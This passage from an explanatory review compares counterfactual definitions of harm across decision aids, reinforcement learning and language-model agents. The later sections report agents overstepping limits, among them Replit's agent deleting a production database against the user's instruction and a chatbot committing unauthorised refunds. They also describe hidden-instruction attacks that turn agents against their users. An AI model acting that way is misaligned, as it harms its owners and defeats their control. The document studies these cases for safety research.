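The claim about utility is right, but the claim about harm depends on where the added variation comes from. If it comes from a separate factor, as in the paper's equation, the expected harm is 0.88 points at 19.3 mg and 0.63 at 17.3 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. If a single hidden factor produces all of a patient's variation, the expected harm is 0.10 at 19.3 mg and 0.14 at 17.3 mg, so the lower dose is more harmful, as the paper claims. Both versions predict the same trial results, so no trial could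 show which is right. The example therefore illustrates the difficulty of learning harm from data better than it illustrates the failure of variance penalties.

### A decision aid that narrows the choices

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, limit harm instead of penalizing it. They consider an expert who must classify something, such as a skin condition, with help from a program that gives her a short list of possible labels, called a prediction set. She must choose from this list. Earlier studies had found that this can make experts more accurate, because they do not have to judge when to trust the program. But if the correct label is missing from the list, an expert who would have been right on her own will be wrong.

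The baseline is the expert working alone. The system causes harm, in this sense, if the expert misclassifies a case with the system but would have classified it correctly alone. The error counts as harm whether or not it hurts a patient.

Straitouri and colleagues start from answers that experts gave on their own and ask how the same experts would have done with the system. They contrast this with the definition of Richens and colleagues, which starts from decisions that experts made with the system, so a hospital would have to deploy the system first. Both approaches measure the same average, the share of cases in which an expert is right alone and wrong with the system, but they need different data. Being able to estimate harm before deployment is a real advantage.

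The estimate depends on an assumption, which in its stronger version is that shortening the set never turns a right answer into a wrong one if the set still contains the correct label. Harm then occurs exactly when the expert would have been right alone and the set leaves out the correct label. A hospital can count such cases from the answers experts give without the set, but it cannot test the assumption, because an expert who has already judged a case cannot see it again for the first time with a different set.

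The weaker version requires only that a shorter set containing the correct label does not lower the experts' success rate. Experiments can test this, but the weaker version gives bounds instead of an exact figure. Suppose experts working alone are right in 80% of cases, and the set leaves out the correct label in 5% of cases, including 3% in which the experts would have been right alone.

| Expert alone | Correct label in the set | Correct label missing |
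|---|---|---|
| right | 77% | 3% |
| wrong | 18% | 2% |

Under the stronger assumption, the harm is 3%. The weaker one allows some experts who would have been right to choose wrongly from the shorter list, as long as others improve enough to make up for it, so the harm could be as high as 3% + 18% = 21%.

Straitouri and colleagues then use a statistical method called conformal risk control to find the settings that keep average harm below a limit the user chooses. At least one setting always meets the limit, because an expert given a set that contains every label works as she would alone. Using human predictions from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

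With a limit of this kind, the family and the hospital in the brain-scan case would have had something to agree on before anyone died. The system missed 30 operable tumours in 1,000 that human readers would have found, and the hospital could have decided in advance whether 3% was acceptable. The hospital would still have had to explain that a stricter limit might save fewer patients overall.

### Treatment in several steps

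In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose a series of actions that brings a high total reward, either by trial and error or from records of past decisions. Richens and colleagues suggest subtracting *λ* times the harm from the reward at every step, with a standard treatment as the default. Li and colleagues developed a similar method that instead penalizes the harm rate, the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action.

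In an illustrative example, four invented patients receive either surgery or medication at each of two steps. Medication is the reference action against which harm is measured. Surgery at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

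The average outcome at the second step is 3 with surgery and 2.75 with medication. A program that subtracts a weight *β* times the harm rate from the average outcome therefore chooses medication if *β* is above 0.5. Some patients who needed surgery then do worse than they could have, but this does not count as harm because medication is the reference.

To estimate the harm rate, Li and colleagues assume a correlation *ρ* between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the harm rate is the probability that a standard normal variable is below

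(*r*′ − *r*)/√(*s*² + *s*′² − 2*ρss*′),

where *r* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation under the chosen action and *r*′ and *s*′ are those under the reference. Suppose surgery has a mean of 3, medication has a mean of 2 and both have a standard deviation of 2:

| Assumed correlation | Harm rate of surgery | Best choice if *β* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | medication |
| 0.5 | 31% | medication |
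| 0.9 | 13% | surgery |

The data are the same in every row, but the assumed correlation changes the decision.

Once a researcher has settled on a correlation, she subtracts the estimated penalty from every recorded outcome and runs an unmodified learning algorithm on the adjusted records. Li and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting policy's harm rate and on how far it falls short of the best policy. They report that in simulations the method reduced harm while outcomes stayed relatively high, and they also applied it to records of HIV treatment.

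A penalty based on a harm rate counts a slight loss as much as a death, although Li and colleagues also define a version that measures the size of the loss. More importantly, the program compares outcomes one step at a time. An operation that causes pain this week and cures the patient next month counts as harmful this week. A drug might also make a patient feel better every week while slowly damaging her kidneys. At each step the program compares the drug with medication for a patient whose kidneys are already damaged, so the damage never counts as harm. The program does consider her worse later outcomes, but it gives the damage no extra weight. The modeller must again choose when to measure the outcome, as with the stolen and refunded money.

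### What a program's behaviour reveals about harm

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, three researchers at Google DeepMind assume that an AI system chooses its actions using an internal causal model that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask what an observer can infer about the harm that this model assigns to the system's decisions, relative to a baseline decision.

Suppose only that the internal model correctly predicts how often each decision succeeds. If a decision succeeds with probability *p* and the baseline with probability *q*, the harm according to the internal model must lie between max{0, *q* − *p*} and min{*q*, 1 − *p*}. A drug trial gives the same bounds. The printed theorem has *p* in place of 1 − *p*, which cannot be right. If both decisions always succeeded, the printed bound would allow a harm of 1, although neither decision could do any harm.

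For a decision that succeeds 80% of the time and a baseline that succeeds 50% of the time, the bounds are 0 and 20%. An auditor who sees only decisions and results may therefore be unable to distinguish a system whose internal model implies that it harms nobody from one whose model implies that it harms one person in five. The auditor can be sure that a system's model predicts harm only if the system chooses a decision that succeeds less often than the baseline.

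The researchers conclude that good behaviour in training is a limited guide to safety. They prove that an observer who knows the environment has changed, but has no information about how, cannot rule out any decision by the system in the new environment. This supports one part of the argument for Theorem 4, because no one can tell from a system's record in one setting how it will treat people in another.

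### Agents that harm their owners

Software agents, programs that use a language model to send emails, move money or run commands, have brought a new definition of harm. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, are concerned with agents that damage the people or companies that deploy them. They give the example of an airline's chatbot that committed the airline to refund terms it had never authorized. On their definition, a series of actions causes owner-harm if two conditions hold:

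- The owner's utility is lower in the state after the actions than in the state before them.
- At least one of the actions is "a proximate or distal cause" of the change from the first state to the second.

Neither condition mentions what would have happened otherwise. The first uses the before-and-after baseline, and the second leaves "cause" undefined, because "proximate" and "distal" describe how close a cause is to its effect without saying what makes it a cause. Earlier cases in new settings show the consequences:

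| Earlier case | Version with a software agent | Owner-harm? | Default action | Harm compared with the default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother's drug stops her son from recovering | The agent cancels a backup that was about to restore lost files | no | let the backup run | yes |
| A car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | The agent takes a shop's website offline before an intruder can wipe its database | yes | do nothing | no |
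| A thief takes half of a lottery prize | The agent earns $10,000 and then pays $5,000 of it to a fraudster | no | earn the money and keep it | yes |

Alice's investment assistant is a problem for the second condition. Suppose it makes the trade that adds $10, and the market then falls so far that she loses $90 instead of $100. She is worse off than before, and the trade is one cause of the change in her account. Read literally, the definition implies that the assistant harmed her. The definition could instead require the action to cause the loss itself, not just some part of the change, but this again raises the question of what it means to cause a loss. For example, if an agent deletes a database a second before a faulty script would have deleted it, the but-for test and Halpern's test give opposite answers on whether the agent caused the loss.

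In their experiments, Zhang and Jiang measure how many harmful scenarios a safety filter blocks, using existing labels rather than the definition to identify harm. The filter blocked all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark about crimes such as hacking and harassment. It stopped only 4 of 27 attacks in a second benchmark, where hidden instructions direct an agent to act against its user. A general-purpose language model did about equally well on both kinds of harm, so Zhang and Jiang attribute the filter's uneven results to rules in it that were written for particular tools.

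One of their explanations for the missed attacks suggests a better baseline. A payment to a criminal can look like a payment to a supplier, and the filter cannot tell them apart unless it knows what the owner asked for. Her request could serve as the default action. The filter would then compare each payment with the one she requested, and paying the criminal would count as harm however much money the agent had earned her that day. Zhang and Jiang already include the owner's authorizations among the facts that a filter needs, so they would only have to move those authorizations into the definition. For the website that goes offline, where the owner gave no instructions, the default would have to be doing nothing.

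### Sessions that can run again

Researchers can often restart a software agent's session from the same point and try a different action, but they cannot go back and try no treatment on a patient who has died after treatment 2. Richens and colleagues note that simulations have this advantage, since a researcher knows the background factors and can observe the counterfactual directly.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this for reported accidents. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database, although the user had told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline, with tests that use the production database, and made a matched copy in which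 the tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one.

They built 108 such replications. Agents based on five current models did the reported damage in 18% to 33% of sessions when the hazard blamed for it was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. A control rate this low removes almost all the uncertainty found in drug trials. One model caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. If the two groups are comparable, the usual bounds imply that the hazard made the difference in 17.7% to 17.9% of sessions, and that at least 99% of the harmful sessions with the hazard would have ended without harm had it been absent.

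This shows an investigator what the hazard did. To find out whether the agent harmed its owner, the investigator has to keep the hazard and change the agent's action instead. Wang and colleagues can also make this comparison, because before testing a model they run a scripted careful policy in the same environment and check that it does no damage. If the careful policy is the default action, its result is the counterfactual outcome that the default-action definition requires, and the investigator can observe it directly.

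They also reran 208 harmful sessions, each with one edit at the first harmful step, and the harm disappeared in 118 of them (57%). These reruns approximate what would have happened in a particular session, but they are not quite the counterfactual of a causal model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a session may end differently even without an edit. To hold the context fixed, an investigator would also have to record and reuse the random choices, or rerun each session many times with and without the edit.

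An offline copy also cannot include everything about the original accident. Wang and colleagues did not have the companies' logs, and they filled gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions. A company that keeps its own logs and a snapshot of its systems could make a more complete copy and estimate the harm from a particular decision without guessing how two unseen outcomes are correlated. It would still have to choose the default action and decide how bad each outcome was.
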